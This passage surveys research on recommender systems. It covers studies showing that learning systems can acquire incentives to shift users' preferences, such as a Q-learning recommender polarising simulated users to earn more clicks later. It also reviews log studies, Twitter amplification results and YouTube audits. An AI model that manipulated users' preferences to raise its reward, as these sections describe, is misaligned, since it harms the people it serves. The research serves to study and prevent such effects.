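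### Incentives that training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that it is harder than it seems to keep a system short-sighted, which is the obvious remedy if looking ahead creates the incentive to change users.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. The change can be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer in its own data. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users want or who its users are. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, the remaining audience may be easier to predict even though nobody has changed their mind.

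Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. Short-sighted training is meant to keep the incentive to change users hidden.

Two very simple environments test whether a system will accept a worse result now to get a better one later. In one, a system predicts two random numbers, and deliberately predicting one badly makes the other easier to predict later. The other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always scores higher in the current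 round, so an agent concerned only with that round should defect. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it corresponds to a system giving up immediate success to change its users in a way that benefits it later.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer procedure that trains many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. Each learner still considered only the current round, but the procedure copied habitual cooperators because they scored 0 at each checkpoint, while habitual defectors scored −0.5. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests.

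Even without an outer procedure, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although its discount factor was zero. An agent that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rounds and the method overestimates the value of cooperating.

A company that runs several short-sighted rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most visits does something similar to the outer procedure. Its selection is much weaker, however, because it chooses once among a few versions instead of repeatedly copying the best of many. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case.

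In one simulated news recommender, showing an article on a topic always raised a user's interest in that topic, and people used the service more or less depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%. Among less accurate systems, population-based training was associated with less drift. Users' interests would have changed in this simulation anyway, because every article shown raised interest in its topic, so the result concerns only how much drift population-based training added.

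The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes one group of users is moved to another before it can benefit. It greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a test for whether a system exploits its influence on users. The test compares the system with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the two would recommend different things in at least one situation, the real system exploits *user tampering*.

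In the two-visit example, the long-horizon system shows politics but would show cooking if angry articles did not affect the reader, so it tampers. The short-sighted system does not tamper, because it shows cooking whether or not angry articles affect her. If she starts with a 51% click rate for politics, a short-sighted system shows politics in either case. It does not tamper under this definition, although her taste changes just as much.

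To see whether a system would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that recommends each user 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing posts 40% of the time, and on centrist and right-wing posts 10% of the time each. Each right-wing post she is shown makes her more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

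A Q-learning system learned to treat left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on much more often. It did the reverse to right-wing users, but it showed the centrist user the posts she liked, because under the rule it could not polarise her. It used the same strategy on simulated users that were not used in its training.

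This is the sacrifice that Russell's claim predicts, but the gain was small. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly converged on tampering even though a safer policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a company in this position could forbid tampering without losing much. The comparison is imperfect because the crude policy would also have shown a left-wing or right-wing user about three opposing posts by chance.

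Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its own reward is calculated. In user tampering, the system still counts clicks correctly, but the user has changed, so several remedies for reward tampering do not apply. One that might apply is scoring recommendations against a fixed model of what the user likes, but a user who later became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

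### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a recommender will change its users before they release it. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a model on past records of what people saw and chose. It estimates each person's preferences at each moment and how those preferences change.
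2. They use the model to simulate the same people under a new recommender, and compare the result with changes they consider reasonably safe. One comparison is with no change at all. The other is with "natural" change, which they define as what would happen under a recommender that picks at random.
3. They train the recommender on a broader score, which adds together how well its items suit users' current preferences, their initial preferences and their "natural" preferences.

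They tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards those more easily satisfied by the content they expect to see. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so a system can get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The table shows the results when the system could train on the simulated users directly.

| How well the chosen items suit | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
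|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the chosen items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-horizon system lost about 30%, which most companies would consider significant.

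In practice a company would have to train and test with the estimated model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it put the unpenalised system's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An estimate that overstates the riskier system's score this much could still help a company choose between two recommenders, but it would be a poor guide to whether either was safe.

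### Is a changed preference a harm?

A feed that gets someone interested in opera has changed her preferences, and she may be grateful for it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who discover what they like only by trying it. In the model, discovery depends on variety, and people learn little from repeated exposure to similar things. The model is therefore a much better defence of systems that broaden what people try than of systems that steer them towards whatever is easiest to predict.

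Krueger and colleagues want to stop rewarding a system for changing people, without rewarding it for keeping them the same. They would still leave room for people to change their minds because of good arguments or evidence.

The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' method needs a baseline, and a good one is hard to find. Their ideal is how someone's preferences would develop if she could consider everything available, which nobody can observe. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, but whatever producers happen to make most of still influences a person who sees random items from a catalogue of millions. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines would flag some harmless changes, and they use the baselines to identify systems that need a closer look. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible definitions of what a system should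 aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Real users may also resist being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. Such people would reduce what the system gains by tampering, but they have to notice the influence first.

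### Long horizons in live systems

A more practical objection is that most deployed rankers optimize for immediate reactions, so they lack an incentive to change users. X's formula, for example, adds up predicted reactions to a single post. But this objection is getting weaker. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that the industry increasingly tries to improve users' long-term satisfaction and keep them coming back.

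YouTube has used reinforcement learning in production since at least 2018, when Chen, Beutel and colleagues described its system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. They mainly wanted to correct for one-sided feedback. In their live tests, as collected in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the main correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and cut the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. These tests compared technical components, so they do not show whether looking further ahead changed users' tastes.

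The correction also helps explain why long horizons are difficult. If the old system showed a video 5% of the time and the new one would show it 20% of the time, each old record of it should count four times. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which optimises whole sessions from logged data, multiplies such ratios across steps. Three ratios of four multiply to 64, and ten to more than a million, so a few unusual sessions could dominate training. YouTube capped its weights at about 20, and viewing time fell by 0.52% when engineers raised the cap to about 148.

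*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty. Directly optimising retention is hard because the results arrive late and are scarce, so the method rewards earlier signs of it, including how far a user follows a "rabbit hole" from one item to the next. The paper reports that the method was effective in live A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the system. A system rewarded for rabbit holes has some incentive to lead people into them. But late and scarce retention results also make it hard to learn a strategy that works only after months of changing someone's tastes.

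### The missing measurement in real users

In all the demonstrations above, the system learned to gain by changing simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would change. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive to change users. They cited studies in which content affected real people's moods, beliefs or preferences, but wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Apparently, nobody has published such a measurement since.

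Newer simulations use language models as users, but these models may only repeat what was in their training data. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those categories higher.

Recent experiments on real people do not isolate changes in their preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix researchers randomly altered recommendations for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. They showed each group more of one category, such as films or series, and less of everything else. This shows how recommendations affect what people watch at the time, but people can watch more films because films are on the screen, without coming to like them more. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced some users' stored preference profiles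 with random ones and found larger absolute effects among users with more extreme preferences. That experiment also changed what the system showed people, and the stored profile is only the system's estimate of their tastes.

A lasting change in users' behaviour can easily be mistaken for a change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort, made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The study attributes this lasting effect to the recommender, which had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and then changed their feeds.

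A direct test would randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a long-horizon ranker for several months. Researchers would then show both groups the same items and compare the groups' choices and stated preferences. This would be difficult without a platform's help, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists platform policies and short observation windows among the usual constraints on experiments with real users.

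## Records of what people were shown and what they chose

Logs kept by platforms and browsers record what real people did, whereas simulated users behave as their designers decide. Researchers have used these logs to measure how narrow a range of news people get and where the narrowing happens. On a social network, it can happen when friends choose which stories to share, when the ranking selects a fraction of those to show the user, and when the user clicks on only a few of them.

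### Three filters on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, measured what users' friends shared, what the news feed showed users and what they clicked. The researchers worked for Facebook, which funded the study and gave them records that outsiders could not get. They studied 10.1 million active American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and the links these users' friends shared between July 2014 and January 2015. A text classifier separated "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport, entertainment and travel. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard stories that at least 20 people with stated politics had shared.

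Each story received an alignment score, the average politics of the people who shared it. If liberals count as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as +1, a story shared by three liberals, one moderate and one conservative scores −0.4. The score describes a story's audience, which may differ from its slant. A story is *cross-cutting* for a user if it aligns with the other camp.

Friends shared hard news with these Facebook users about 3.8 billion times. About 900 million of those shares appeared on the users' screens, and they clicked 59 million times. The table uses the rounded figures from *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), on the company's research site.

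| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| In a random selection of what Facebook users shared | 45% | 40% |
| In what their friends shared | 23% | 34% |
| In what appeared on their screens | 22% | 33% |
| In what they clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends accounted for most of the narrowing, especially among liberals, and ranking accounted for much less. Among stories that friends shared, liberals were 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting one than a congenial one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. If a liberal's friends share 100 stories, 23 of them cross-cutting, an 8% cut removes about two of the 23.

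Conservatives were then 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on one that matched their politics, and liberals 6% less likely, after adjustment for each story's position in the feed. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic concluded that individual choices limited people's exposure more than algorithms did. That is true of the conservatives in their sample, but ranking had a slightly larger effect than choice for the liberals.

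Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each political side, 96% saw a story from the opposing side and 54% clicked on one. For stories from their own side, the figures were 99% and 87%.

### The argument over the 2015 study

Christian Sandvig, of the University of Michigan, criticized the study in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015). Only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics, and the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements, leaving about 4% of users. People who state their politics on their profiles probably read political news differently from people who don't.

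The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the sample was 25% of active American adults. The two percentages seem to be shares of different totals. If 10.1 million people are 25% of the total, the total is about 40 million. That is far fewer than the number of Americans on Facebook, so it presumably leaves out people who rarely logged in or never interacted with hard news. The researchers agreed that their users were probably more political than most. In a preliminary analysis, users with milder politics had more cross-cutting stories at every stage, so the study may overstate how narrow an ordinary user's news was. It is harder to guess how the sample affected the comparison between ranking and choice.

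Sandvig thought the comparison made no sense, because users choose from what the ranking has already selected. The ranking also learns from their choices. If a conservative keeps skipping liberal stories, the system will show her fewer of them, and some of the narrowing that counts as her choice this month will count as an effect of ranking next month. How much narrowing is attributed to ranking rather than choice therefore depends partly on when someone measures it.

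Both estimates also leave out any clicks that cross-cutting stories lost because Facebook placed them lower down. The estimate for ranking counts only whether a story reached the screen, and the estimate for choice removes the effect of position. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Sandvig quotes, considered the effect of position on clicks the study's main lesson.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing later conceded that the 2015 conclusion had ignored the systems that suggest whom to befriend. So software may have contributed to the largest filter in the table as well, but the study has no estimate of how much.

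### Browsing histories and search results

Facebook's logs don't include what people read elsewhere. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao examined the browsing histories of about 50,000 American news readers in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016). The articles that different readers reached through social networks and search engines were further apart politically than those they reached by going directly to a news site. But social networks and search engines also brought readers more material from the side they liked less.

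Social media can widen the political distance between what two people read while also showing each of them more from the other side. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each read one moderate newspaper that leans slightly their way. Their reading is politically close, but neither sees anything from the other camp. On social media, each might read mostly more partisan articles from their own side, which increases the average distance between them, and a few from the other side, which adds variety. The effects were modest because most reading began at the home page of a favourite site, usually a mainstream one.

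A browsing history shows which pages someone opened but not which links they ignored. For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded both. Around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers answered surveys and installed a browser extension that saved their Google results and the links they followed. In both years, the news sources they visited were less reliable and more closely matched to their own party than the sources in their search results. The researchers concluded that people's own choices led them to partisan news more than Google's ranking did.

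This is good evidence about search in those years but weak evidence about feeds, where people don't type queries. Google has also since started placing AI-written summaries above many of its links, which changes what people see and how often they need to click.

### Whole websites or single stories

For the 2020 election, Facebook's parent company Meta worked with outside academics on a much larger version of the 2015 study. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook*, used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that users could have seen in their feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. They reported that ideological segregation was high and rose at each step. They also found a large set of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience, where most of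 the misinformation circulated, and no equivalent set with a liberal audience.

Segregation here refers to an index that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed for news audiences. Each item's score is the conservative share of its audience. The index is the average score of what conservatives saw minus the average score of what liberals saw. It is 0 if the two groups see the same items in the same proportions and 1 if they see no items in common.

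The index depends on whether an "item" is a domain (a whole website, such as yahoo.com) or a URL (the address of a single story). Suppose a site publishes two articles. Ninety conservatives and ten liberals read one, and ten conservatives and ninety liberals read the other. By domain, the audience is half conservative, so the average conservative share is 0.5 for both groups and the index is 0. By URL, the average conservative share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for conservatives and 0.18 for liberals, so the index is 0.64. This can happen on real websites. YouTube hosts videos for every camp, and liberals and conservatives may share different columnists from the same newspaper.

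In the 2020 data, segregation measured by domain rose after ranking. Segregation measured by URL was much higher before ranking, but ranking made no meaningful difference to it overall, as Messing (2023) pointed out in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a letter to *Science*. In a longer post, he suggested that ranking may have favoured links to news sites over links to mixed sites such as YouTube. The domain figures count a partisan YouTube video as mixed, so showing fewer such videos would raise segregation by domain even if the stories people saw were just as partisan as before. Messing also cited a 2020 feed experiment in which ranking reduced political content from like-minded sources compared with a chronological feed.

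González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue that the overall average combined opposite effects. When segregation was measured by URL, ranking increased it in posts from friends and Pages (the public profiles of organisations) but greatly reduced it in posts from Facebook groups. Ranking also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics. A separate measure of how far stories' audiences split into two distant camps was higher after ranking, whether calculated by domain or by URL.

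Messing is right that the URL figures do not support a general claim that Facebook's ranking segregated its users. But people who got their news from Pages did not benefit when ranking made other people's groups more mixed.

These Facebook studies all measure a story's slant by its audience. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured it from the text. Experts rated articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing), and the researchers trained a language model on 3,033 of those ratings. They then used the model to score about a million articles that roughly 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

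The researchers then estimated which articles registered Republicans and Democrats had clicked on through Facebook. The average slant of the two groups' articles differed by 0.78 points, or 89% of the difference between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score, the gap shrank by about a third, so older studies that scored whole outlets would have missed that part of the gap.

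The gap was about 70% larger when the researchers used Facebook's own labels for liberals and conservatives instead of party registration, probably because the labels pick out strong partisans. This suggests Sandvig was right to worry about the 2015 sample.

Differences in the articles users were shown accounted for 83% of the gap in what they clicked on. That figure combines the effect of ranking with the influence of friends and followed Pages, so it is compatible with the 2015 conclusion even though it leaves little for clicking to explain. In the 2015 study, too, most of the narrowing happened before anyone clicked. Braghieri and colleagues roughly estimated that feeds which simply reflected what friends shared would be at least 60% as polarised as the real ones. They could not determine how much of the remainder was due to ranking.

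Their data also update the comparison by Flaxman, Goel and Rao. In a separate browsing panel, news read after starting from social media was only slightly more polarised than news read after starting from a news site's home page. Home-page visitors differed almost entirely in which outlets they chose, whereas social media users also differed in which articles they read from the same outlet.

### Twitter's unranked accounts

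When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological one, so it could directly compare the two. It assigned new accounts in the same way. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) compared the chronological group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. Most of the paper's authors worked for Twitter.

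They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The reach of a set of tweets is the number of people who saw at least one of them, and

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 6% of the ranked group and 3% of the chronological group, the amplification is 100%. An amplification of 0% means ranking did not change the party's reach.

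The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, a few by more than 200%. In Canada, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Spain, it amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

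Among individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification in the countries tested, although ranking amplified some politicians by as much as 400% and reduced the reach of others. Overlapping audiences can explain why the results for parties and individuals differ. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 10,000 people to 20,000. Without ranking, politicians in the same party have no readers in common, so each party reaches 20,000 people. With ranking, one party's politicians both reach the same 20,000 people, while the other's reach separate groups totaling 40,000. The first party's amplification is 0% and the second's is 100%, although ranking amplified all four politicians equally.

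Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country, which counts against the common belief that ranking favours extremes. For American news, the result depended on which media ratings were used. By one set, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. By another, the partisan left got the least amplification of all except perhaps the neutral outlets. The researchers declined to say which ratings were better. They also did not establish why the right got more amplification. Parties use Twitter differently, so a system that only predicts engagement could favour one side without any political preference in its design.

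Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about ranking than the Facebook logs, but ranking still affected the chronological group. They saw tweets that users of the ranked timeline had chosen to share, and they got the same personalised trends and suggestions of accounts to follow. Huszár and colleagues therefore thought their figures probably understated the effect. By 2020, the two groups had also spent up to four years choosing whom to follow while using different timelines, so the comparison does not show what would happen if an ordinary user switched ranking off for a day.

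Reach also doesn't measure how much of a feed a party or outlet fills, since one tweet counts the same as fifty. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts themselves and found that news outlets took up much more of the chronological timeline than of the ranked one. Twitter's ranking has changed completely since 2020, so the finding of an advantage for the right applies to a system that no longer runs.

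### Polarisation by age and country

Population surveys offer a rougher check on the claim that the internet increases polarisation. If it does, polarisation should have grown fastest among the people who use the internet most. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested this in a 2017 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They combined eight survey measures of polarisation into one index and found that it had risen more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who were far more likely to be online. Seven of the eight measures individually showed the same pattern.

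The three economists then compared countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, first circulated in 2020 and later extended to twelve rich democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States. It rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Britain, Germany and Japan, though people in all twelve use social media.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet, let alone ranking, was the main cause of polarisation in America. They are compatible with a smaller effect, and neither study measured ranking. Older people might watch more partisan television, for example, which could hide an effect of ranking on the young. People who never log in also hear about online quarrels through newspapers and politicians. Much of the period covered by the comparison between countries came before ranked feeds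 existed, and the same feed might do more damage in a country with two hostile parties than in one governed by coalitions. Many more older Americans have joined social networks since the age comparison was made, so it is no longer a good guide to who is exposed.

### The feed that nobody recorded

Reviewers of this research have reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. In *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems*, Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) report evidence of filter bubbles in the studies they reviewed. But they treat "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as two fields' names for the same thing, so their conclusion does not separate the effects of software from the effects of people's own choices. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) classified 144 studies by method. They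 warn that it is hard to establish causes from observational studies, in which everyone has the same kind of system, even when the data are large and representative.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. González-Bailón and colleagues knew what 208 million people could have seen on Facebook and what they did see. But ranking had also influenced what people could have seen, so those posts can't be treated as the feed they would have had without it. Users had built up their friends, Pages and groups over years of ranked feeds and automated suggestions. Their friends shared stories that the ranking had shown them, and publishers had learned to write headlines that did well on Facebook. If the company had switched ranking off, all of this could have changed, along with how long people scrolled and whether they came back the next day.

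## Tests of video recommendation with automated accounts

Researchers who run automated accounts can control what each one watches, which they cannot do with the users in a platform's logs. They can also give two accounts the same history, change one thing, and compare the recommendations. Most of these tests concern YouTube, because critics accused it of gradually leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. In a 2018 *New York Times* article, Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

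### How the tests work

A researcher builds a viewing history, such as 100 videos from conservative channels, for an automated account, often called a *sock puppet*. The account then follows recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the video that YouTube lists as "up next", and records what the platform offers at each step. Afterwards the researcher labels the recorded videos by political slant or by how extreme they are.

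Early audits often used anonymous accounts with no viewing history, according to *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, and some researchers then began to build personas with particular tastes. An account without a history shows what YouTube recommends to a newcomer, but the accusation was about what YouTube does once it has learned what someone likes.

Results also depend on how a video's political slant is measured. Many studies give every video the slant of its channel, although CNN, for instance, has published videos that appeal mainly to the right. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) instead looked at the people who tweeted about each video and counted how many well-known left-wing and right-wing figures they followed, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. If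 the total is 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

Viewing recommendations on TikTok can change them, because each video plays as soon as it loads and TikTok may treat it as watched. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts on partisan channels. To check that TikTok had learned each account's politics, they then had to devise a way to collect recommendations without playing the videos.

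### Commenters who moved towards the extreme

O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2013) reported in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* that people who opened an extreme-right video on YouTube were highly likely to be recommended more. This finding concerns people who had already found such videos. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) studied how people come to watch them in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*.

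The researchers sorted political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny endorsing them, and "Alt-right" channels promote them openly. The full dataset, which included ordinary media channels for comparison, covered 349 channels, 330,925 videos and more than 72 million comments. They had no viewing records, so they used comments to trace who watched what.

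In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos but not on Alt-right ones. About 12% of those the researchers could still track a year later, more than 60,000 people, had commented on an Alt-right video. The rate was at most 5% for people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had previously commented only on videos from the two milder groups.

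This is good evidence that the audiences overlapped and that many people moved towards the Alt-right, but it does little to explain why they moved. They might have followed a link from a friend or searched for a guest they saw on a podcast. Comments are also an imperfect measure of an audience, because some are hostile and most viewers never leave one. The researchers tracked movement only towards the Alt-right, so the study doesn't show how many people moved back.

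The researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who picks among them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as videos. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation kept the viewer inside the 349 channels, whereas more than three-quarters of the real video recommendations led out of them.

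None of these recommendations were personalised, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought it was hard to tell what effect the recommender had on the movement they found.

### The 2019 change, and records of what people watched

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that this had cut the time people spent watching recommended "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50%, and by 70% on channels they did not subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, noted that nobody outside the company had checked these claims against data on what users did.

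*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing histories, which cover people who never comment. The data came from a panel of more than 300,000 people and covered 2016 to 2019, so most of it predates the change. The far-right audience was a small and stable share of YouTube's news audience, and its members also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as a session went on, as they would if each recommendation led to something more extreme. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing.

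Recommendations still led to many of the extreme-video views in that panel. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2023 audit, reports that 8.5% of these views came from the home page and 31.8% from recommendations beside other videos. Browsing histories do not record ignored links, so YouTube could have recommended extreme videos much more often than people watched them.

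### A hundred thousand trained accounts

Researchers who use automated accounts can record everything that YouTube offers those accounts. Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 accounts by having each one play 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. They then saved each account's home page and followed its "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

Home page recommendations usually matched the political leaning each account was trained on. The first recommended video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. YouTube still recommended a video from the opposing side first to 16% of very-left accounts and 8% of very-right ones.

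Following the recommendations made less difference. Very-right accounts were shown 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, while very-left accounts had no lasting increase. The average slant of the congenial videos barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. The researchers considered these shifts too small to matter politically.

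The researchers also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which the share declined. Yet 36% of accounts came across at least one such channel. Both results can be true because each account follows many recommendations. If each recommendation has an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, an account that follows 20 has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of encountering at least one.

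The 2022 preprint, which used the same accounts and data, concluded that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". It put the shift in slant at 0.78 to 0.83 on the right and −0.80 to −0.86 on the left. The journal version reported a smaller shift and no longer called it meaningful.

Audits also disagree about the direction of any political bias. In the 2023 audit by Haroon and colleagues, accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right material got home pages that leaned heavily right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports the opposite lean from an audit of 360 accounts. One possible reason for the conflict is that only the 360-account audit used logged-in accounts.

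### Counterfactual bots

An ordinary audit has no record of what a viewer would have watched without following recommendations. For example, an automated account might copy a far-right viewer's history, follow recommendations, and find that a fifth of the videos it plays are far-right. This does not show that YouTube pushed the account towards the far right, because the viewer might have chosen even more far-right videos.

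For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; journal version 2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues took sequences of 120 videos that real people had watched from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right viewers made up only about 1% of these histories, so the researchers oversampled them. The final sample had 125 histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 showed light, medium or heavy far-right viewing.

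For each case, four logged-in bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, they behaved differently:

- The control bot kept watching what the real person had watched.
- The "up next" bot played the first video in the sidebar each time.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked from the top 15 on the home page.

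The researchers repeated this two or three times per case, because YouTube does not give identical accounts identical recommendations. This produced 1,304 separate runs. They then calculated

gap = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched.

Each video got its channel's score. Scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, and "far right" means more than two standard deviations above zero. The gap is the average score of a person's videos minus the average score of the "up next" bot's videos, so averages of 0.20 and 0.12 give a gap of 0.08. On the right, a positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have played.

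| Rule the bot followed | Baseline gap | Extra gap for each far-right video among the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

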